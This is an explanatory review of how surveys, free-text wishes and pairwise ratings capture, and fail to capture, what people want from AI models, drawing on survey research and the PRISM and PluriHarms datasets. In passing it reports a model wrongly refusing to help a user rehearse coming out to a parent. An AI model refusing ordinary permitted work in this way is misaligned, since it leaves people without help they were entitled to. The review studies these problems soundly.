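# The limits of user surveys as a measure of what people intend from AI systems, and other ways to elicit preferences at scale

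## What a survey answer can and cannot say about what someone intends

Preference elicitation means getting people to express what they want, through anything from a one-line questionnaire to a long interview. Developers of AI systems depend on it to build systems that act on people's wishes. The cheapest method is the survey, in which many people answer the same questions. Surveys rely heavily on closed questions, which respondents answer by choosing from a list or scale the researcher set in advance. Open-ended questions let respondents use their own words, but someone has to interpret the replies.

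Surveys enter AI development at several points. Companies ask users how satisfied they are with a product, and pollsters ask the public how AI systems should behave. Annotators, whom developers recruit to judge a model's answers, fill in rating forms. These forms are also a kind of survey, since the annotator has to answer a question by choosing from a fixed set of responses. Errors on them are especially harmful because developers train models directly on the results.

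### Intent, preference and value

Suppose a chatbot's developer asks users how much they care about various qualities in an answer, and one user moves the slider for "concise answers" to 80 out of 100. The PRISM study used sliders of this kind and also collected written wishes from the same people. The 80 is hard to interpret on its own, but if the same user gave "detailed explanations" a 60, the difference suggests a preference, meaning that a person ranks one option over another in a given context. This is a stated preference because the user reported it on a scale. If the developer had inferred the ranking from the answers the user picked, it would be a revealed preference.

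The developer still knows little about the user's intent, meaning what the user wants the system to do or bring about, including conditions and reasons the user may not have stated. The rating doesn't show when brevity matters, and the same person may want two lines when checking a date and two pages when reading through a tenancy agreement. It also doesn't show what the user would give up for brevity, such as a caveat. "Concise" could mean few words, no small talk or no repetition, so a system could fit the rating but annoy the user by cutting the wrong thing.

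A survey answer also leaves out the user's reasons. A value is a standard that a person uses to judge which options are worth choosing, so it can be a reason for a preference. One user might choose 80 to save time, and another because they believe padding hides mistakes. Although their ratings match, they would probably disagree about a short answer that left out its sources.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human wishes or values, often conflates these ideas. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. Most (79%) neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. One paper listed "concise", "humorous"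 and "sycophantic" among the preferences it sought to optimise.

The 82% figure is rough. Coders agreed on this item 85.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was a moderate 0.467. The sample also leans towards preference-based methods because the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles. Coding disagreements are very unlikely to account for the whole gap between 82% and 9%, though a different sample might narrow it.

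Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A more basic problem is that a rating may not measure a preference.

### How ratings become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train language models using people's ratings. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, or rate a single answer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements so that it predicts how much people will like an answer, including answers no annotator has judged. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

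Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes each annotator has a preference and that the form captures it. If either assumption fails, the reward model still learns to predict the clicks, whatever caused them. They accept that many judgements are sound, particularly where one answer is clearly better, but they doubt open-ended or value-laden judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, harmful or emotionally supportive.

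### Four steps from question to answer

Survey methodologists have a standard account of where errors arise. In *Background Papers*, for a 1980s seminar on cognitive science and survey research, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divided the respondent's task into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Their running example is a health survey that asks respondents whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The right-hand column below applies the same steps to the slider for concise answers.

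| Step | Error in the doctor question | Possible error in the "concise answers" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: understanding the question | The respondent counts this calendar week and the one before, instead of 14 days back | The user takes "concise" to mean "without small talk"; the developer meant "short" |
| Retrieval: recalling what is relevant | Two similar visits merge into one memory | The user remembers yesterday's rambling answer and forgets the long ones that helped |
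| Judgement: weighing what came to mind | An upsetting visit seems more recent than it was | One irritating episode counts for more than months of ordinary use |
| Response: choosing an answer | The respondent leaves out an embarrassing visit | Two users who care equally pick 60 and 80 |

Survey respondents can get even simple facts wrong. Tourangeau and colleagues cite a study in which some people misreported whether they had had a birthday within the past six months, probably because they could not turn the phrase into a date. Questions about attitudes leave more room for error, since the respondent has to decide what the question covers. In some surveys, people answered a general question about happiness differently depending on whether it came before or after a question about their marriage. One explanation is that people who had just been asked about their marriage took the general question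 to be about the rest of their lives.

Answering a question can also change how someone answers it later. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on immigration and tariffs with 2,243 people. Some participants answered a closed question, explained their answer to an AI interviewer and later answered the same question again. Their later answers were further from the middle of the scale. The result comes from a preliminary draft and covers two political topics, but it leaves open whether the quick answer or the considered one is the person's real view.

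Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that research on the four-step account was still productive but had neglected motivational and social sources of error. For example, an annotator hurrying to finish a batch can understand every question and still answer carelessly.

### Answers from people who have no opinion

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The classic evidence comes from a panel study of American voters that Converse analysed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had picked a side at random.

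Converse then used the third round of interviews to work out what kind of change this was. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but the 1956 answers predicted them just as well. He proposed a "black and white" model in which one group holds perfectly stable views and everyone else answers at random.

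If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews belongs to the random group, and their second answer should be unrelated to their third. The data fit this prediction almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electric power. They fit less well on other questions, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

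Suppose a share *s* of people hold a fixed view and the rest flip a coin each time they are asked. The proportion who give the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that proportion is 13/20, *s* is 0.3, so seven respondents in ten would have no view to report. A single poll would not reveal this. If the 30% with fixed views split 80 to 20, the poll would show 59 to 41, which looks like a divided public.

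*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviewed the dispute over Converse's reading. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the instability on the questions rather than the respondents. Robert Erikson's reanalysis led him to reject the black-and-white model in its literal form. Converse had anticipated part of this objection. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the fixed questions on that issue. The questions seem to have worked reasonably well for people who already cared about the subject.

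Smith thought the sharp division was misleading and suggested a continuum between having an attitude and having none. He also reported evidence that does not depend on Converse's model. When a survey explicitly offers "don't know" as an option, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from conservative to liberal, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Evidently, many people without a settled view will pick an answer if they have no easy way to decline. Ghafouri and colleagues see the same risk in annotation, where people must rate even a generic greeting from a chatbot.

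### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

People can also form a preference while answering, so that it depends on the wording and the context. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated the effect with pairs of bets like these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
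- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

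Carelessness cannot explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what the data would look like if each student had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it. In the version of that model closest to their results, the two possible mismatches between choice and price would be equally common. Instead, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1%. The pattern persisted when 14 students played for real money after long individual instruction. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

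Their explanation is that people attend to different things in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so they can give more weight to the odds. Several participants described doing this. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of those who had played for money, most eventually changed an answer, but two insisted that both responses reflected their true feelings.

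The finding is relevant to RLHF because annotation forms also vary in format. The same person may rank answers differently when scoring each one than when choosing between two. Constructed preferences still provide something to train on, while non-attitudes offer nothing comparable. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

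### Reliability, validity and weak correlations

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated, while validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give very consistent, and therefore reliable, ratings. But those ratings have poor validity if the developer wanted to know whether answers were emotionally supportive, and repeating the question would not reveal the problem.

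The simplest test of reliability is to ask the same people twice and correlate their answers. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* notes that this approach typically assumes that nobody's real position has changed between the two surveys and that nobody is repeating an answer from memory.

Low reliability also weakens the apparent link between one measure and another. Treat each recorded answer as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people. Random error makes the answers more spread out, but it adds nothing to what the two measures have in common. Since a correlation divides the shared variation by the spread of each measure, the extra spread pulls it down. The result is the attenuation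 formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose the true correlation between how much people want concise answers and how consistently they choose them is 0.6. If the record of their choices has a reliability of 0.5 and the survey rating has a reliability of 0.7, measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.5 × 0.7, which is about 0.59. The researcher will therefore observe a correlation of about 0.35, and even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.59. Converse made the same point about political beliefs, arguing that instability in one belief limits how strongly it can correlate with any other, however stable the other is.

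Measurement error may therefore partly explain a weak correlation between what people say and what they do. The formula assumes that errors are random and unrelated to each other, but the preference reversals violate that assumption because the errors in the students' prices ran in a consistent direction. The formula also cannot correct for a question that measures the wrong thing. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.35 needs separate estimates of the reliability of both measures before concluding that people act against their stated wishes.

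## The PRISM study: the same people's stated priorities, written wishes and ratings

To check whether survey answers match the way people judge real AI responses, researchers need both from the same people. To collect both for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies.

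Each participant started with a survey. They rated statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The software recorded each rating as a number from 0 to 100 but did not show the number. Participants also imagined instructing an AI model and wrote two to five sentences on how it should behave.

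Participants then held up to six or seven conversations. In each, they typed an opening message, up to four of 21 language models replied, and they rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated the highest-rated reply on seven attributes from the survey, rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and commented in their own words.

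Participants' slider answers in the survey correlated only weakly with their ratings of the same attributes after the conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may struggle to state their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. But a participant who cares about safety may have found every reply unsafe, or have asked only about recipes, where safety rarely matters. Some participants may have picked a rude model because it made the task more fun. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that the survey answers were wrong.

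The sample also skews white, Western and educated. Nearly half the participants came from the British and American parts of the study, and all participants read English.

### What depends on the 2023 models

Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were among the best available then but are now several generations old. The researchers told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, but the average was 89. Many replies had faults that are rare in current models. About 13% of the opening replies stopped mid-sentence because they hit the output limit, and a few included a made-up next message from the user.

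Any finding about which features earned high ratings depends on these models. A preference for 100 words over 50 is weak evidence about a choice between 500 and 1,000. The sliders and written wishes are less affected because participants completed them before seeing any replies, but they still reflect what people had heard about AI by late 2023.

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the participants back for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), and showed them the wishes they had written two years earlier. Of these, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, although 46.8% chose to edit it. The paper describes the edits as small, but they averaged 121 characters, which is a lot for texts that were typically about 40 words long. Some participants may also have agreed because they were reluctant to disown something they wrote. The broad wishes seem to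 have changed less than the details.

Participants in the follow-up again preferred longer replies. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the model's odds of being the participant's favourite by 1.57. The replies came from versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, so the effect is not limited to the 2023 models. However, the replies were short, averaging roughly 260 to 355 characters.

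### Comparing stated priorities with ratings

The most detailed comparison of PRISM's sliders and ratings is a working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analyses 29,347 opening replies rated by 1,396 participants. It compares replies only with other replies to the same message from the same participant, which removes differences between harsh and generous raters and between easy and difficult requests.

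Most people rated nearly every attribute as important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7. Chen and colleagues therefore converted each person's slider answers into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average across the seven attributes and dividing by the spread of their answers. They excluded 33 people from this part of the analysis who gave all seven attributes the same rating and so had no relative priorities.

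The test itself asks whether people who give an attribute a higher priority also reward it more:

weight a person gives an attribute = average weight + *γ* × that person's priority for it

The weight is how many rating points a reply gains from a standard-sized increase in the attribute. If stated priorities carry over into ratings, *γ* should be positive.

The hard part is measuring the attribute. Chen and colleagues first used text proxies, which a computer can calculate from the words of a reply. They counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and cautionary phrases such as "be careful" for safety. Averaged over the seven attributes, *γ* was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. With these proxies, stated priorities had no detectable relation to ratings.

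They then measured the attributes using other participants' ratings. Participants had rated how factual, creative or safe each winning reply was, and a model's reputation on an attribute is the average of these ratings. Chen and colleagues calculated the reputations from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so no one's own ratings contributed to the reputations used in their test. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities predicted. This time *γ* was clearly positive. The table shows the results, with standard errors in brackets, when both measures are in the same statistical model.

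| Attribute | Text proxy | *γ* with text proxy | *γ* with model reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the user's values | Similarity to the participant's description of their values | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.29) |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 (0.17) | 0.31 (0.30) |
| Fluency | Absence of cut-offs, repetition and invented dialogue | −0.20 (0.31) | 1.43 (0.34) |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.36 (0.28) | 0.71 (0.34) |
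| Range of viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 (0.27) | 0.94 (0.28) |
| Safety | Cautionary phrases | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.27) |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the user's message | 0.40 (0.31) | 1.50 (0.39) |
| Average | | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.85 (0.23) |

The result for the text proxies is better evidence about the proxies than about the survey. Chen and colleagues checked whether each proxy tracked what participants said they saw in the winning reply. Only the proxies for fluency and range of viewpoints clearly did. Participants did not see replies with more numbers and names as more factual, or replies with cautionary phrases as safer. If a proxy doesn't measure factuality as people understand it, there is no reason to expect people who value factuality to prefer replies that score higher on it.

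The result for model reputations partly supports the survey. People who put helpfulness above their other priorities tended to favour the models that others found helpful. General model quality doesn't seem to fully explain this, even though the reputations were very similar across attributes, with an average correlation of 0.92. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average *γ* fell from 0.93 to −0.06. (The correct pairing gives 0.93 rather than 0.85 when reputations are the only measure in the statistical model.) When they removed general quality from the reputations, *γ* shrank to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero.

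A model's reputation averages many people's judgements, so it contains less random error than a single text feature. By the attenuation formula, that difference is enough to produce a stronger link. Reputation also describes a model rather than a single reply, so the result cannot show that participants noticed the attribute in the text they read. Chen and colleagues added the comparison between measures after writing their analysis plan, and they treat it as exploratory.

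The weak result for "reflects the user's values" probably has a simpler cause, which is that people's values differ. A model that reflects one participant's values may offend another, and an average reputation cannot capture that, however good the survey question is. The slider ratings varied widely, since participants disagreed more about the importance of this attribute than about any other.

### What the survey did not ask about

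Response length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings in PRISM, but the survey had no slider for it. A standard-sized increase in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the user's message. The survey also did not ask about lists and headings, which were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, or about language that refused a request or disclaimed having opinions, which was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

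The survey has this weakness in common with all closed questions. Several of the 332 participants who used its "Other" box noticed the gap and asked for short or concise answers.

Asking participants for their reasons did not supply the missing information. Their ratings of how much each attribute had influenced their choice closely followed how well they thought the reply had done on that attribute, and had almost no relation to the reply's measurable features. Participants also judged longer replies to be more factual and to cover more viewpoints. A participant could therefore sincerely report choosing a reply because it was informative, while a reward model fitted to the same ratings learned to favour length. Participants may also have partly reconstructed their reasons, since they gave them after the conversation and at the same time as they judged the reply.

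The written comments were more useful for predicting ratings. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect comments asking for shorter or longer replies, then compared each participant's comments with their ratings in other conversations. Participants who asked for shorter replies gave length less weight in those ratings. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining ratings they had already given. The relative priorities from the sliders did not detectably improve the prediction.

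This comparison puts the sliders at a disadvantage, because none of them covered length. It shows that a concrete request predicts how people respond to a concrete feature, but not whether people have to make the request in their own words. A slider labelled "short answers" might have predicted their responses just as well. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such direct questions against people's later choices.

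Processing free-text comments can also lose much of their information. An independent coder read a sample and found that about three-quarters of the comments the rules had flagged did ask for a change in length. But the rules caught only around a fifth of all such requests, mostly missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. The share of people who wanted longer replies is probably well above the 24% that the rules found.

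### Why six conversations are too few

If surveys leave out features that matter, a developer could try to learn each person's preferences from their ratings instead, but this would take a lot of data. PRISM participants held a median of six conversations and rated about four opening replies in each. That gives little more than 20 ratings per person from which to estimate the weights of 12 text features.

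Chen and colleagues found good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, especially over length. But when they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.021. This is partly because the same person's weights change from one request to the next. For most features, this variation was at least as large as the lasting differences between people.

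Such a low correlation doesn't mean that the lasting differences are absent. Chen and colleagues simulated participants with real differences of the size they had estimated, gave them the same number of conversations, and still obtained a correlation of only 0.044 for length. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability improves as a measure gets longer, gives a rough idea of what would be enough:

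reliability of a record *n* times as long = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of half a person's record, which is about three conversations. With *r* at 0.044, a respectable reliability of 0.7 requires an *n* of about 51, or roughly 150 conversations per person. The formula assumes that the extra conversations resemble the first few. A regular chatbot user might have that many conversations, but few research participants would.

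Chen and colleagues also ran a held-out prediction test, which checks a method on judgements by the same person that the method has not seen. Their baseline model knew nothing about the individual and still put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. They then added different kinds of personal information:

- the sliders, linked to text features, changed accuracy by −0.23 percentage points
- the sliders, linked to model reputations, changed it by 0.02 points
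- feature weights learned from the person's other ratings changed it by −0.02 points
- comments about length and formatting from other conversations raised it by 0.13 points

Even the gain from comments is uncertain, because the researchers compared 12 kinds of information without adjusting for the number of comparisons. A better general model, still with no personal information, scored 1.11 points above the baseline. The sliders helped little in predicting a particular choice, and the person's own past ratings were hardly better. They helped predict how high a person's ratings would be, but not which reply the person would prefer.

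The follow-up found much the same with real users. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. When participants compared four models' first replies, they picked the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the shared one 28.5%, and the standard model, which had no PRISM training, 22.0%. Most of the improvement over the standard model came from learning what people in general like.

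### What people wrote when they had no list

The written wishes avoid one problem with the sliders, because participants chose what to mention. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 of them. One researcher read every answer, then sorted them using a codebook of values adapted from a framework that draws on a psychological theory of basic human values. For each value, she recorded whether the participant asked for it, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them.

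Almost half of participants (49%) asked for truthfulness. The next most common values were warmth and friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

These figures look very different from the sliders. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100 on its slider, yet only about half the participants asked for truthful answers unprompted. Creativity averaged 69.8, while 9% mentioned creativity or curiosity in writing. The sliders and codes don't measure exactly the same things, but the gap probably comes mainly from the format. It is easy to agree that something is important, whereas a 40-word answer has room for only a few wishes.

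Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the written answers as "top of mind". The median participant finished the survey of around 20 questions in 13 minutes. People may have mentioned whatever they had recently seen in the news and left out qualities they took for granted. The 49% is therefore best read as the share of people for whom truthfulness came to mind, rather than the share who care about it.

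### Conflicting meanings of truthfulness

Most people who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating. Those who did elaborate wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed research. Still others wanted facts that were unpopular or that they thought political correctness suppressed.

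These wishes are compatible on many questions, but they conflict on subjects such as vaccine safety, where one reader wants the scientific consensus and another regards it as propaganda. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a participant who saw accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. They do not report how many people held each view, so the study shows that the conflict exists but not how common it is.

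Like the slider for concise answers, a slider for factuality would hide this disagreement. Free text shows it only when people explain what they mean, and most did not, so a follow-up question would have helped.

### Disputes over human-likeness and guardrails

Participants disagreed on other subjects, such as whether a model should seem human, which about 15% mentioned. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings. Supporters wanted natural conversation or empathy, and some wanted empathy even though they thought it would be false. Opponents wanted distance from the model, and a few worried that it would replace human relationships.

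Guardrails, the limits that lead a model to refuse a request or attach a warning, came up in 11% of answers. Among these participants, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, while opponents saw the limits as censorship. Others had mixed feelings because models had wrongly applied the limits to them. One described a model refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

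Free-text answers are useful for finding such disputes, but they measure them poorly. Of 1,500 people, only 131 asked for human-likeness and 76 rejected it. The views of the rest are unknown, and people who feel strongly are probably more likely to raise the subject. Once researchers know the dispute exists, they would measure it better by asking everyone a closed question.

### Wishes with conditions attached

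Many participants attached conditions to their wishes that a slider for human-likeness could not record. One wrote that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others rejected abusive language unless the user requested it, or wanted different behaviour when children were present.

PRISM encouraged this kind of answer by asking participants whether the model should behave differently in different contexts, with professional help and storytelling as examples. Participants may have meant the conditions they gave, but the wording of the question partly explains how often they gave them.

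Comparisons between two replies can capture the difference between "by default" and "if requested", although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that they cannot. A reward model scores a reply together with the user's message, so it can learn that people like slang when they have asked for it and dislike it otherwise. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point in *PRISM-X*, that training on pooled ratings can teach a model preferences that depend on the request. In practice, though, the training data must include enough examples both with and without the request, whereas a written rule can state the distinction in one sentence.

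### How far to trust the coding

The two human coders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Agreement with the language model was similar, at 0.55 on the sample and 0.51 on the full set. The full-set figure is not fully independent, because the main coder had seen the language model's results before she finished her own coding.

The coders disagreed mostly over warmth and friendliness and over customisation, which covers adapting to both situations and people. Truthfulness is easier to recognise, and its lead of 26 percentage points is too large for ordinary coding differences to explain. The order of the values below it is much less certain, because four of them lie between 21% and 23% and another coder could easily rank them differently.

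The codebook also limits which of the participants' freely written wishes reach the results. Its categories mostly describe human values, so requests for protection from harm by chatbots were placed under national and family security. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale deliberately left out specific requests about brevity and style to focus on broader values, but in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, concrete comments about length were the ones that predicted ratings.

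### Does hallucination show that developers misread preferences?

Models from well-funded companies still hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fact, even though users clearly want accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take this as a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want.

The inference is weak, because a developer can know exactly what users want and be unable to build it. Developers are also unlikely to have overlooked the preference for accuracy. It was the most common wish in the written answers and had one of the highest averages on the sliders, so even a cheap survey would have found it. Persistent hallucination is at least as good evidence of a technical limit as of developers not knowing what users want.

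The argument is more plausible when applied to the ratings, because people may want true answers but be unable to tell which answers are true. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes. These numbers are tiny, and the checkers treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source within 30 minutes. But difficulty judging accuracy fits the finding that longer replies seem more factual. Training on such ratings could reward the appearance of accuracy even when everyone involved wants accurate answers.

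Their best evidence is a study by Luo and colleagues, cited in their discussion. It found that models' confidence closely matches their accuracy before developers train them to be assistants, and that the match then gets worse. A lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation, since the models had it and lost it. To find out whether ratings are responsible, researchers could have some annotators judge replies with the verified facts beside them and others judge the same replies without them. If the informed group chose the accurate replies much more often, the problem would be the information annotators have.

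## Consistency checks on two human-feedback datasets

The usual alternative to a questionnaire is the pairwise comparison used in RLHF. Annotators judge real text instead of describing their tastes in the abstract. This avoids some of the problems with sliders, but annotators can still pick an answer without having a preference.

### What a 75% choice rate can mean

Developers commonly convert these choices into rewards using a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gives the standard form:

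probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It equals 50% when the rewards are the same and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The difference in rewards is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators choose A. If they choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

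The result is 1.1 regardless of why the annotators chose A. Each of the four invented groups below chooses A 75% of the time, but the groups differ in how often people would give the same answer twice.

| How the group reaches 75% | Same answer twice, same wording | Same answer twice, wording switched |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it three times in four | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three-quarters always pick A and one-quarter always pick B | 100% | 100% |
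| Half always pick A and half pick at random | 75% | 75% |
| One wording makes everyone pick A; with the other, everyone picks at random | 75% | 50% |

A difference of 1.1 is a fair description of the group that leans towards A. In the group split between people who always pick A and people who always pick B, it hides a real disagreement. In the group where half the people pick at random, everyone with a view prefers A, so 1.1 understates their preference. In the last group, the difference partly reflects the wording of the form. Developers can't tell these cases apart if each annotator judges each pair only once.

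*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the few true retests, in which ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The answers came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, so judgements are unstable for newer models' answers too, not just for the faulty replies of 2023.

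The retest is too small to show which row of the table fits best. Its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and even the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating all choices as the same kind of evidence. They sort responses into four types. Two of these, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, are known from survey research. The third, measurement artefacts, comes from problems with the task, such as confusion about the scale. The fourth, genuine preferences, reflects annotators' own values or tastes, even if their views are not fully settled.

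They propose several checks for telling these types apart:

- **Repetition:** annotators rate the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- **Rewording:** annotators rate the same request in different words. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- **Order:** annotators see the same two answers in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests that they are taking shortcuts.
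- **Related items:** annotators rate several items that involve the same value. Unrelated ratings suggest that they have no coherent position.
- **Group differences:** researchers test whether different groups understand a term such as "helpful" in the same way, using statistical tests or interviews. The other checks miss this problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran the repetition check on PRISM and the rewording check on a second dataset of harm ratings. They did not run the order or group checks on either dataset.

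### Repeated ratings in PRISM

For the repetition check, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They found 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and classified them by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
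| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

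The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings or annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall, because they examined only people who had changed their scores.

They also classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they present this as evidence for their categories. But they chose that label largely because they could think of no preference someone might hold about a greeting, so the pattern mostly follows from how they sorted the cases.

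It is also unclear how many of the 44 are true repetitions. PRISM had no planned retest, and the task took about 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, so some of the 44 cases could be identical replies on one screen. Others may come from separate conversations, where the same words can be more or less suitable. Participants also rated each opening reply next to as many as three others, so a greeting could look worse beside a friendlier one. These differences in context can hardly explain a range from 10 to 100, which could instead reflect carelessness.

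The broader figures have a similar problem. Before narrowing the search to 44 cases, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings. The prompt was identical in 135 of these pairs, but the reply was identical in only 65. In the other 71, the participant rated two different replies and may have scored them differently because they preferred one.

The same problem probably affects the claim that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. The paper's appendix reports nearly the same rate, 54.9%, for a pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, and four opening replies to the same message can form six pairs, so there are up to about 48,000 such pairs. If these make up most of the pool, the 54.9% largely reflects people liking some replies more than others.

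### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of prompts rather than AI answers. 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of existing safety-test prompts at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected the 150, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels. Raters disagreed most in the middle-to-high range.

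No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar ones and found seven pairs. They judged three of these to be the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
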